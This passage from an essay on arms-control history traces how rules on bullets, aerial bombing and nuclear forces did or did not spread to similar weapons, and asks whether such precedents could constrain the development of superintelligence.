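The early rules on bullets support such limits. When Britain defended its expanding bullet at The Hague in 1899, the head of the commission answered that the wording of the proposed ban resembled that of the 1868 agreement on explosive bullets, which Britain had approved. Critics in Parliament had already accused the government of ignoring the spirit of that agreement. Although the 1868 agreement did not cover the new bullet, it made the bullet much harder to defend.

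Rules on bombing had a weaker effect. In 1915 France justified its first large raid on German factories by saying that they made poison gas, so it apparently felt it needed an excuse. The rules that lawyers drafted in 1923 never took effect, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court used them in 1963 to judge the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 1923 rules shaped how people argued about bombing but did not protect the cities. Detailed rules came in 1977, 78 years after the first ban.

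Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading military powers met to discuss arms control. If meetings alone created a habit of restraint, the Second World War should have been more restrained than it was. Someone who traces a modern treaty back to an older rule can also easily forget the rules that led nowhere, such as the medieval ban on the crossbow.

Nuclear agreements show that small limits can last without preserving larger ones. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the two countries still follow more modest Cold War measures, such as warning each other before certain missile launches. They also kept the communication centers that Washington used on September 11, 2001, to assure Moscow that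 American forces on alert were not preparing to attack Russia.

A rule seems to spread most easily to weapons that resemble the one it first covered in both form and military value. A firm promise about nuclear launch could plausibly be extended to the software that warns of attacks, because false alarms endanger every nuclear state, but it would do much less to persuade a government to give up superintelligence. Even for bullets, extending the ban from explosive to expanding ones took 31 years, and many of the people who most want a limit on superintelligence do not think they have that long.
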